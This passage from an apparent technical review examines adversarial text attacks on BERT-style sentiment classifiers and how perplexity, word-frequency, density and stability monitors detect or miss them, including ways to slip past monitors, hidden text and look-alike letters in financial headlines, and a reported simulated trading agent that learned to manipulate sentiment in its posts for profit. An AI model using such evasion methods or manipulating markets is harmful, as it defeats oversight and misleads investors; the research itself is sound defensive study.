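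Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label reviews altered by five synonym attacks on BERT, with 50 texts per attack and dataset. For their own attack, LBA, the volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of MR sentences. The other four attacks scored lower on both datasets. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation that LBA preserves the original meaning. That seems reasonable for IMDB, but on MR the volunteers disagreed with the original label on nearly three in ten sentences, so a good part of the attack's success there may not be valid.

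They also gave attacked texts to GPT-4o, which had labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly. After LBA's edits, it gave 66.2% of them their original label. Across the five attacks and two datasets, its figures were within 4.2 points of the volunteers'. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace human judges, but the comparison isn't exact because the texts GPT-4o labelled came from attacks with a smaller query budget. Two judges can also have the same average while disagreeing about individual texts.

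GPT-4o's other answers also differed widely between questions. It gave the original label to 94.7% of LBA's Yelp reviews, but rated only 32.4% of them as fully understandable.

### Can a language model replace the human judge?

The DecisionRobust tests use language models to check labels, which assumes that the models' judgments of edited texts largely match a person's. This is doubtful for typos. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether small edits had kept the meaning of a text. The model accepted every formatting change and 74% of word-level changes, but gave low scores to character edits such as look-alike letters, although Tran thinks readers recover the same meaning from them. A checker that scored edits this way would reject valid character attacks. The evidence is weak because the test used only six input texts and no human ratings.

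Tran also found a rank correlation of 0.57 between embedding similarity and the language model's verdicts. When an edit passes both checks, the second may therefore add less evidence than it seems to.

Typos can also impair models that judge text for other purposes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested how well models predict which of two long answers people prefer, and found that DeepWordBug's edits lowered GPT-4o's performance by 9% to 10%. Models can make the opposite error by overlooking damage. *YESciEval* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters roughly agreed with people about normal scientific summaries but rated deliberately damaged ones too generously. Agreement with people on clean text is therefore poor evidence that a model can judge attacked text.

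*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding when a model can replace human annotators. The procedure is for annotation tasks in general, so to use it here, a tester would first need people to label a sample of attacked reviews that contains enough typos and substitutions to test the model on both.

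## Experiments with perplexity monitors and other detectors

A perplexity monitor's detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, so a tester has to set one rate before measuring the other.

### How to test a monitor

A sound test has six steps:

1. Choose the language model that computes perplexity, and decide what to do with texts that are too long for it.
2. Score a large set of unedited reviews like those the service receives.
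3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold to match. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is the perplexity that 5% of the unedited reviews exceed.
4. Check the false alarm rate on a fresh set of unedited reviews.
5. Attack the classifier, and keep only the valid attacks that fool it.
6. Report the share of these that the monitor flags, separately for each kind of edit.

A tester could instead pick the threshold that best separates the attacked reviews from the unedited ones. That would make the monitor look better than it is, because an operator doesn't know which attack to expect.

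The fresh set matters because a strict threshold depends on very few reviews. With 1,000 unedited reviews and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the ten most improbable reviews determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

The detection rate should cover only successful attacks, because failed ones do no harm. A search that fails usually keeps editing until it reaches its limit, so failed attacks tend to contain more edits and are easier to flag. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the monitor flags 40% of those and 90% of the 200 failures. Including the failures raises the detection rate from 40% to 50%.

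Reporting one detection rate for different kinds of edit is just as misleading. A monitor that flags 90% of typos and 10% of synonym substitutions catches 50% of an equal mix of the two. An attacker who finds this out will use only synonyms, and the monitor will then catch 10% of the attacks.

Most tests use attacks that weren't designed to evade the monitor, and these are easier to detect. An attacker who can guess which language model computes the scores can reject any edit that would push the score over the threshold. Attackers can also target the detector itself, as the RedHerring attack of 2025 shows.

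### The ROC curve and its area

Researchers often compare monitors by trying every possible threshold and plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose five unedited reviews have perplexities of 40, 60, 90, 150 and 400, and four attacked reviews have perplexities of 70, 120, 300 and 500.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
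|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0% | 25% |
| 200 | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 75% |
| 65 | 60% | 100% |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked review scores higher than a randomly chosen unedited one. The attacked review scores higher in 14 of the 20 possible pairs here, so the area is 0.70. A perfect monitor has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The area falls below 0.5 if attacked reviews tend to be more predictable than unedited ones.

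Two monitors with the same area under the ROC curve can differ greatly in usefulness. For example, one monitor might score 40% of attacked reviews higher than any unedited review, but be unable to tell the other 60% from unedited reviews. Its area is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and it detects about 41% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Another monitor's scores might follow a bell curve for unedited reviews and the same curve shifted upwards for attacked ones. If its area is also 0.70, it detects only about 6% of attacks at that false alarm rate. An operator who can't tolerate many false alarms therefore needs to know the detection rate at a low false alarm rate as well as the area.

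### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10,000 reviews, 1% of them attacked. The monitor detects 65% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the other reviews.

| | Attacked | Unedited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 65 | 495 | 560 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 9,405 | 9,440 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 65 of the 560 flagged reviews, or 11.6%, were attacked. The monitor is 13 times as likely to flag an attacked review as an unedited one, but there are 99 times as many unedited reviews.

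If a share $\pi$ of reviews contains an attack, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.66%, with no loss of detection, for half of the flags to be right. In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lowers the detection rate. If attacks were more common and appeared in 10% of reviews, 59% of the flags would be right with no change to the monitor.

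An operator whose staff read the flagged reviews might accept checking 560 of them to find 65 attacks. Deleting flagged reviews automatically would also remove 495 honest ones.

### Perplexity after each kind of attack

Abad Rocamora and colleagues, whose "goodd" example showed how much one typo can raise perplexity, also measured the average GPT-2 perplexity of texts edited by each of 11 attacks on BERT. The table gives the results for SST-2 and AG News, whose news articles are much longer than SST-2's sentences. GBDA and TextGrad, which are word attacks, and CWBA, a character attack, use the classifier's gradients. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton's attack tries single-character edits throughout the text and keeps the best.

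| Attack | Kind of edit | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | words | 296 | 193 |
| TextGrad | words | 335 | 298 |
| BERT-Attack | words | 347 | 118 |
| BAE | words | 351 | 78 |
| TextBugger | mostly characters | 397 | 225 |
| TextFooler | words | 539 | 334 |
| Charmer | characters | 569 | 161 |
| Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton | characters | 610 | 278 |
| Charmer, fast version | characters | 645 | 220 |
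| DeepWordBug | characters | 700 | 483 |
| CWBA | characters | 1,207 | 758 |

Character attacks generally produce text with higher perplexity than word attacks do. Averaged over the attacks in the table, perplexity on SST-2 is 688 for character attacks and 374 for word attacks. On AG News, it is 354 for character attacks and 204 for word attacks. GBDA and TextGrad produce text with low perplexity on SST-2 partly because their optimisation objective includes perplexity.

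Some attacks that edit characters have lower perplexity than word attacks. On SST-2, TextBugger has a lower perplexity than TextFooler, perhaps because it sometimes replaces whole words instead of misspelling them. On AG News, Charmer has a lower perplexity than three of the five word attacks. It makes fewer than four character edits per article on average, while TextFooler's substitutions add up to an edit distance of 53. A few typos have little effect on the perplexity of a long text, whereas TextFooler puts strange words throughout the article. The number of edits and the length of the text can therefore matter more than whether the edits change characters or words.

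These averages can't be converted into detection rates, because the comparison doesn't include the perplexity of the unedited texts and an average doesn't show how much the scores vary. If nine attacked sentences had a perplexity of 100 and a tenth had 5,000, the average would be 590, slightly higher than Charmer's on SST-2. A monitor with a threshold of 500 would still miss nine of the ten.

### Rewriting can lower perplexity

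A monitor that flags only high perplexity will miss an edit that makes the text more predictable. You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, measured such cases in a study of poisoned training data, where an attacker plants examples that teach the classifier to react to a hidden trigger. The poisoning itself is a different subject, but they compared each text's GPT-2 perplexity before and after the change:

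| Change to the text | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Short nonsense string, such as "cf", added | +488 | +15 |
| "I watch this 3D movie" inserted | −146 | +24 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5, no style given | −363 | −18 |
| Rewritten as a sports commentator | −312 | −3 |
| Rewritten in Gen-Z style | −268 | +21 |
| Rewritten in biblical style | −224 | −16 |

On SST-2, even film reviews rewritten in biblical English were more predictable to GPT-2 than the originals. You et al. note that SST-2 has odd formatting, with uncapitalised names and extra spaces around punctuation. They gave the rewritten texts the same formatting, so formatting can't explain the drop in perplexity. Most of the drop is probably because many of the originals are incomplete excerpts from reviews, while a language model tends to write complete, fluent sentences. AG News texts come from professional journalists, so there was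 much less to smooth out, and perplexity changed little.

Inserting a sentence lowered average perplexity on SST-2, presumably because the added words are easy to predict and so reduce the average surprise per token. The insertion can still be obvious to a reader, as in one example where it interrupts "harmless diversion and little else" just before "little".

The SST-2 prompts specified the sentiment GPT-3.5 should give each review, so some rewrites didn't keep the original label. This probably has little effect on perplexity, because positive and negative reviews can be equally ordinary English.

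The figures also show that unedited SST-2 sentences can have high perplexity. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so an average fall of 363 means the originals averaged more than 363. Four of the five word attacks in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' comparison scored below that. This comparison between the papers is rough, because they may have scored different sentences and a few extreme scores may have raised the average. It still suggests that a perplexity of 350 on SST-2 is poor evidence of an attack.

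An operator could also flag text with unusually low perplexity. You et al. point out that perfectly formed sentences may give away a language model's text in some settings. But this rule would also flag people who write plainly or use a language model to polish an honest review.

### Emoticons and overlapping scores

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoRAG*, tested perplexity as a defence for retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a language model answer a question. In the attack, adding a single emoticon to a question made the system fetch planted documents containing the same emoticon, even if they were unrelated to the question.

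An emoticon usually consists of several rare tokens, so it should raise perplexity. The monitor detected a high share of the edited texts, but it also flagged a high share of the clean ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that perplexity alone can't separate the two. In their user study, people found garbled text noticeable and alarming but found emoticons natural.

A BERT-based detector trained on texts with and without added emoticons recognised the edited ones with over 99% accuracy. It covers only emoticons, and its accuracy on that dataset may not carry over to reviews. Honest reviewers use emoticons too, so a detector that had only learned to recognise emoticons would wrongly flag many genuine reviews.

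### Why monitors miss attacks

Fluent edits, such as BAE's swap of "great" for "decent", escape perplexity monitors because the edited review is still ordinary English. An attacker can favour such edits by making fluency part of the search, as GBDA and TextGrad do.

Honest but unusual reviews, such as those full of slang or sentence fragments, lead to missed attacks because the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them. If 5% of honest reviews have a perplexity above 900, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can't flag an attacked review that scores 600. Setting the threshold using tidy prose would catch that review, but it would also flag many honest reviewers, probably including a disproportionate number writing in a second language.

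A monitor can miss invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, if a service removes them before computing perplexity but passes the original text to the classifier. The monitor then scores an ordinary review, while the classifier may receive broken words. The simplest solution is to clean the text once and use the cleaned version for both. The service can also record which characters it removed, since a zero-width space inside "wonderful" is itself suspicious.

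Perplexity monitors also miss attacks because the scoring model differs from the classifier. A large language model trained on many misspelled reviews may assign a fairly high probability to a common typo, even though the same typo breaks a word into meaningless fragments for a small classifier. GPT-2, which dates from 2019, may also add false alarms by giving low probabilities to ordinary words that became common later. Using one model for both scoring and classification would remove some of these differences.

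The classifier and the perplexity monitor may process different parts of a review. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so if the software cuts off the rest, an attacker can edit the beginning and add several paragraphs of bland text after the cutoff. The added text has no effect on the label, but it lowers the average perplexity of the whole review. Measuring perplexity over short windows would prevent this attack.

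### Word frequency

Other detectors use different signs of an attack, such as word frequency. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, noticed that word attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews, a typical replaced word had occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and its substitute about 80 times.

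Word frequency probably falls in these attacks because the original word was already a common choice and most of its synonyms in a thesaurus are rarer. The search for damaging words doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the fall was even larger, from about 2,000 occurrences to 30, when Mozes and colleagues replaced random words with random synonyms.

Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), uses this pattern as follows:

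1. Find every word in the review that is rarer than a chosen limit.
2. Replace each one with its most common synonym or close neighbour in an embedding space, if that is more common than the word itself.
3. Run the classifier on both versions.
4. Flag the review if the classifier's confidence in its first answer falls by more than a set amount.

In one example, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a sentence that praised a romantic comedy. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier then switched its prediction from positive to negative, with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, and the prediction returned to positive with 99.9% confidence. The attack's validity is doubtful, since readers may not take "odoriferous" as praise, but the example shows how the detector works.

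The table gives the share of successful attacks on RoBERTa that FGWS flagged.

| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| GeneticAttack | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| False alarm rate | 9.3% | 11.4% |

Mozes and colleagues set the detector to flag at most 10% of a separate set of unedited texts. The 11.4% is above that maximum, which is why a threshold needs checking on fresh reviews. They used one of the simpler attacks in the table to help choose the frequency limit, which may have made the detector look slightly better against similar attacks.

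The GeneticAttack result is especially relevant to the weakness of perplexity monitors because this version of the attack already accounted for fluency in its search. It used GPT-2 to compute perplexity in a short stretch around each replacement. FGWS still caught 81.5% of the attack's successful examples on IMDB.

At false alarm rates of about 1% and 5%, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacks on IMDB and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the rate. Replacing rare words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unedited reviews by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

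Researchers often evaluate detectors on equal numbers of attacked and unedited texts, as Mozes and colleagues did. On such a set, about 85% of the SST-2 texts that FGWS flagged in the PWWS test would contain an attack. If attacks made up 1% of incoming reviews and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only 5.5% of the flagged reviews would contain one.

An attacker could avoid FGWS by using only substitutes that are as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, this restriction made the attacks much less effective because it left fewer words to choose from. Mozes and colleagues designed FGWS for word attacks only. Misspellings are also rare, but FGWS may have no replacement for one like "wondreful" because a thesaurus doesn't list synonyms for it.

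### Density of internal representations

A classifier computes its scores from an embedding of each review, and the embeddings of unedited reviews with the same label tend to lie close together. The embedding of an attacked review may lie where there are few unedited ones, even if the review's wording looks normal.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues proposed a detector based on this idea in 2022. It shortens the embeddings, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training texts of each label, and flags a text if the density at its position is too low. The fitting method limits the influence of outliers, which could otherwise widen the distribution enough to cover attacked texts. The detector needs no examples of attacks. It had the highest area under the ROC curve in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, word attack and classifier.

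Density has an advantage over perplexity because it is computed from the classifier under attack, which rules out a mismatch between two language models. But an honest review about an unusual subject could also lie far from the training texts. The operator still has to set a threshold using ordinary reviews and accept some false alarms.

### Stability when words are missing

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tests how much a text's internal representation changes when the detector hides a word. Attacked texts often lie close to the boundary between two labels, where small changes have large effects, so Tuck and Verma expected the representations of these texts to be unstable too.

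GPS, a detector that doesn't use perplexity, ranks a text's words by importance using gradients, then masks each of the top 20, one at a time. For each masked word, it measures the cosine distance between the text's embeddings before and after masking. A small neural network takes these distances and the importance scores, arranged in the original word order, and predicts whether the text contains an attack.

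On average, hiding a word moved the embedding of an attacked text about twice as far as the embedding of an unedited text (0.028 against 0.014). Hiding randomly chosen words gave almost the same ratio. But the detector was usually more accurate with words chosen by gradient, so knowing which words are unstable seems to help.

The table gives the range of detection accuracy on IMDB and Yelp reviews, with RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa, as the classifiers.

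| Attack | Accuracy of GPS |
|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 92.7% to 96.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% to 91.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 75.5% to 87.0% |

The paper's summary reports an accuracy above 85%. Against BERT-Attack, accuracy ranged from 75% to 87% and was below 85% in five of the six combinations of dataset and classifier (AG News was one of the datasets). BERT-Attack tends to make fluent edits, so GPS is least accurate on a kind of attack that perplexity monitors also detect poorly. Its accuracy is still well above guessing.

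GPS learns from examples of attacks, and how well it works depends on which attacks it is trained on. A detector trained on BERT-Attack had an F1 score of 0.844 on that attack, but one trained on DeepWordBug's typos scored only 0.649 on it. That is lower than the 0.667 that flagging every text would have scored if the test set was half attacked and half unedited. Changing the kind of review did less harm, as a detector trained on attacked Yelp reviews scored 0.878 on IMDB.

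Tuck and Verma acknowledge that GPS requires access to the classifier's weights. A company can therefore use it to protect its own model, but not a classifier it rents from a service that returns only labels. Masking 20 words also requires 20 more runs of the classifier per review, although masking 5 words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50.

A detector with 90% accuracy would still raise mostly false alarms on a typical review site. If it were wrong equally often on attacked and unedited texts, it would flag 90 of the 100 attacked reviews in the earlier example and 990 of the 9,900 others, so about 8% of its flags would be right. Combining detectors could catch more kinds of attack but would also raise more false alarms. If three independent detectors each flagged 5% of ordinary reviews, about 14% of those reviews would be flagged at least once.

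## Attacks on commercial services and edits found in real text

The main attacks on live commercial sentiment analysis services date from 2018 to 2022. Newer studies tested altered financial news in laboratories and simulated markets, so they show what could happen to a trading system without documenting a real case.

### TextBugger against nine live services

TextBugger tries several edits at each important word and keeps the most damaging one. In 2018, Li and colleagues used it on IMDB reviews and MR sentences to attack nine online sentiment services. They also attacked fastText, a free model rather than a live service.

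| Service | Clean accuracy, IMDB | ASR, IMDB | Words changed, IMDB | ASR, MR | Words changed, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 86.9% | 3.8% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 98.8% | 4.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 96.8% | 4.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 95.7% | 4.8% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 91.7% | 4.2% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3% | 4.1% | 90.2% | 3.1% |
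| Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0% | 1.4% | 94.1% | 3.5% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2% | 8.9% | 87.0% | 5.7% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7% | 6.1% | 94.8% | 5.1% |

The attack changed an average of two or three words per IMDB review to fool Amazon's service and about 19 to fool TextProcessing. In one review, the edits "Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k" changed Amazon's output from 100% negative to 89% positive.

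If the success rates cover only reviews that each service first labelled correctly, accuracy on IMDB fell to zero for Microsoft and Amazon, about 26% for Google, about 30% for Mashape and below 8% for the other five services. Some of the successful edits may have changed the score only slightly, because Li and colleagues used zero as the boundary between negative and positive scores for Google and IBM. An edit that moved a score from −0.1 to 0.1 would count as a success, although a customer might treat both scores as neutral.

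The attacker also needed to query the service while making the edits. When Li and colleagues made the edits using their own small models and sent only the edited texts to Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, between 14.5% and 39.5% of the attacks succeeded.

Microsoft's spelling checker, which protected fastText fairly well, also cut the attack's success rate on IMDB from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft's sentiment service and to 20.8% against Amazon's, though the attack didn't search for new edits with the checker in place. Microsoft's sentiment service apparently didn't include the checker, which was sold as a separate product.

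The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem in their next versions. It is unclear whether they did, because no one seems to have published a repeat of the full test. *Fall of Giants* reported in 2021 that invisible characters in hateful tweets affected 11 of 12 commercial services, including products from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. CheckList tested products from three of these companies with sentences written in advance, so it measured something else. The 2026 attacks on Jev show that typos can still easily fool a commercial model, but Jev is a general decision model.

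In 2025 the security consultant Max Andreacchi revisited TextBugger's idea with "l33tspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. He tested open models, not live services, on one negative sentence and its Spanish translation. DistilBERT's label for the English sentence stayed the same, but the labels from all three Spanish models changed. One sentence per language is very little evidence of how often this happens. The disguised Spanish sentence, as printed, also contains an accidental typo.

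### Disguised words that people write

TextBugger's designers chose edits they thought would confuse a classifier, whereas Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected edits that people had already written. They took 18.3 million texts from nine datasets, including tweets, search queries, and comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. Much of this text is abusive, and they expected it to contain many disguised words.

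They found the disguises by sound:

1. Give every word a code for how it sounds. The starting point is Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, which keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530.
2. Read look-alike characters as the letters they imitate, so that "0" counts as "o" and "@" as "a". For a stricter match, keep the first two characters of the word instead of one.
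3. Group all the words that share a code.
4. To find disguises of a word, take the members of its group within a small edit distance.

This method links "republikan" to "republican" and "demokRATs" to "democrats". Le and colleagues count more than 600,000 such variants. The method can't distinguish deliberate edits from typos, so the collection probably contains many typos, as well as some unrelated words that sound alike.

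Le and colleagues compared these variants with machine-made ones by generating disguises of offensive words with four attacks and looking for them in real comments. Their own attack, ANTHRO, draws on the collection. VIPER replaces letters with accented versions.

| Attack | Disguises found on Reddit | Disguises found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
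| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

The Reddit test covered only five swear words and counted a disguise only if at least 50 people had used it. The news test covered more than 3,000 offensive words. Both tests favour ANTHRO because its variants came from the same kinds of site. Even so, most of TextBugger's supposedly human-looking misspellings didn't appear in any of 34 million news comments.

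People disguise words for other people to read, so they tend to keep the sound and often add something. "DemocRATs" contains an insult, "diiirty" adds emphasis, and "de-pres-sion" is still easy to read aloud. An automated search only has to lower the classifier's score. TextBugger produced different words when it turned "dumb" into "dub" and "garbage" into "garage". When crowdworkers and professional annotators compared toxic comments altered by TextBugger and ANTHRO, they more often chose ANTHRO's version as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. Some said they had seen similar spellings on Reddit or YouTube.

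These disguises are also harder to correct automatically. In tests on classifiers of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, adding a spelling corrector to other clean-up steps cut TextBugger's average success rate from 81% to 66%, but cut ANTHRO's only from 81% to 74%. Correctors learn common misspellings, but a writer can always invent a new one by repeating another letter.

Le and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud's live sentiment service. ANTHRO succeeded 80% of the time, or 86% when it could also use TextBugger's edits. These rates are similar to those Li and colleagues reported for Google four years earlier, but the edits were different and Google may have changed the service between the tests, so we can't tell from the results whether the service had become safer.

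A disguised word in a real comment is not necessarily an attack, since most people who write "diiirty" presumably don't have a sentiment classifier in mind. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a follow-up database of such words, calls them perturbations and reserves the term "adversarial" for texts that change a model's answer.

### Financial news

A wrong label can cost money if a program trades on it. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) describes work by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT-4's scores of headlines predicted the first price reaction and the later drift, especially for smaller companies and bad news.

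In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) attacked an older method, still used by finance researchers, that scores a text by looking up its words in a list of positive and negative terms. He used GPT-3 to reword negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a human-labelled collection, and the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. This was a laboratory test, and the method is easy to attack because a writer only has to avoid the listed words. Leippold recommended models that use context, such as BERT.

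In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) attacked financial sentiment classifiers by using GPT-4o to reword financial sentences while keeping their meaning. Johnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, gives an example in which "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" becomes "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". The second version omits the percentage, but readers can calculate it from the two profit figures. Johnsen's claim that anyone with access to GPT-4o could flip the output of classifiers inside trading systems goes too far, because the attack is white-box and a trading firm is unlikely to share its model's weights.

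Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured the effect of attacks on trading profits in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. Their system combined price forecasts with sentiment scores from FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. It started with $1 million, traded ten large US stocks in a 14-month simulation, and made 19.22% without an attack.

Each attack altered the headlines about one stock on a single day, and the whole simulation was then run again. The first of two edits replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes. This barely changed the sentiment score, but the system could no longer match 99.1% of the headlines to the right stock, so it lost that news. The second edit added the words "losses and layoffs" in web code that browsers don't display, which changed the sign of FinBERT's sentiment for 65.6% of headlines.

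The look-alikes reduced the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average and the hidden words by 3.18. In the worst case, either edit to Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the return by 17.7 points, nearly the entire profit. Altering Nvidia's headlines on the following day raised the return by 4.58 points. One changed trade alters how much money is available for later trades, so the size of any single loss depends heavily on luck, and the averages are more informative than the worst case.

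The hidden words are a poor example of fooling a classifier, because "losses and layoffs" is bad news and a lower score for a headline containing those words is somewhat reasonable. The fault is in the software that passes the classifier text readers can't see.

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models, three of which appear below with FinBERT.

| Model | Headlines matched, unedited | Headlines matched, look-alikes | Sentiment reversed by hidden words |
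|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, often detected the Cyrillic letters and restored the name. A short program that converted the look-alikes back also stopped the first attack completely, but it was designed for exactly those characters. All of the models tested now have successors, so the figures are partly out of date.

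Rizvani and colleagues found that only one of four common programs for collecting web pages removed the hidden text, and none converted look-alike characters by default. They concluded that the trading platforms Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB were vulnerable because the platforms did little to clean such data. They warned the platforms' maintainers in September 2025 and didn't attack any live trading account.

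Other trading studies are less closely related to small edits. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) generated subtle misinformation for simulated Bitcoin traders and found that the misinformation worked less well when the traders could also consult past prices. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) trained a program that could trade in a simulated market and post on social media. It learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts.

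Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, gave simulated trading agents openly visible false news, which changed their decisions 62% of the time. An agent that believes a false report has read it correctly, so this isn't a classification error. But removing a cue such as a named source or the word "BREAKING", while keeping the false claim, cut the success rate of some reports from 100% to zero. Real customers may soon face this risk, since the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts in 2026.

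### Why attacks would be hard to see

None of these studies documents a case in which someone outside research used small edits to fool a sentiment classifier. The financial incidents they mention involved false news. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Rizvani and colleagues also mention the Emulex fraud, which used a false press release. They searched more than 25,000 papers for research on such attacks, not for incidents, so their failure to find earlier work on altered headlines doesn't show whether criminals have tried altering them.

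They also surveyed 27 people in financial technology, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead a model into a bad trade. The question was about plausibility, so these answers don't show that anyone had seen it happen.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A classifier that labels a bad review "positive" doesn't produce an error message, and its confidence may increase, as o3's did on average when the hidden words were added. In the trading simulation, the system usually still made money, so its owners could have noticed the loss only if they knew what it would have earned with the original headlines.

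An operator who finds "terrib1e" in a misclassified review can't tell from the text whether the writer was attacking the classifier, dodging a word filter or joking. In Li and colleagues' study with human readers, 34.5% of all the errors in the sample were there before the TextBugger attack. Readers found 38.0% of these existing errors but only 30.1% of the ones TextBugger added.

A company can also lose the evidence of an attack when it replaces its model. An investigator who resubmits the suspicious review may then get the correct label, and without a copy of the old model, nobody can check whether the review fooled it.

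An attack that searches for a successful edit may send the classifier many nearly identical queries, but only the company that runs the classifier sees them. A review site or news publisher sees the published text. If these are different companies, they would have to compare records to connect the queries to that text.

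## Whether stronger attacks are more visible

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, describes an inherent trade-off between an attack's strength and its ability to go unnoticed, which the survey seems to call "saliency". If this trade-off held in general, the most damaging attacks would also be the easiest to catch.

### Eleven attacks on one classifier

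Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran eleven attacks on the same fine-tuned BERT with the same SST-2 sentences. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. The last three columns give each attack's rank by attack success rate (ASR), its rank by edit distance, and the squared difference between the two ranks.

| Attack | Kind of edit | ASR | Edit distance | Similarity | ASR rank | Distance rank | Difference squared |
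|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | words | 66.38% | 10.10 | 0.83 | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| TextBugger | mostly characters | 68.49% | 5.97 | 0.91 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| BERT-Attack | words | 69.57% | 12.19 | 0.87 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| CWBA | characters | 72.92% | 8.55 | 0.53 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| GBDA | words | 83.37% | 12.20 | 0.85 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton | characters | 90.94% | 2.22 | 0.85 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
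| TextGrad | words | 94.04% | 21.61 | 0.75 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| TextFooler | words | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.82 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Charmer, fast version | characters | 100% | 1.74 | 0.89 | 10.5 | 2 | 72.25 |
| Charmer | characters | 100% | 1.47 | 0.90 | 10.5 | 1 | 90.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation is +1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ attacks with rank differences $d_i$, it is

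$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squares add up to 272.5, so $\rho = 1 - 1635/1320 = -0.24$. With eleven attacks, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than about 0.62 in either direction, so this is close to no relationship.

The stronger word attacks made larger edits, while the stronger character attacks made smaller ones, and combining the two groups hides both patterns. Among the five word attacks, the two rankings differ only in the order of TextFooler and TextGrad, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is +0.90. Among the six attacks that mainly edit characters, the squared differences add up to 66.5, which gives a correlation of −0.90, or −0.93 with a correction for the tie between the two Charmers.

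### How much eleven attacks can prove

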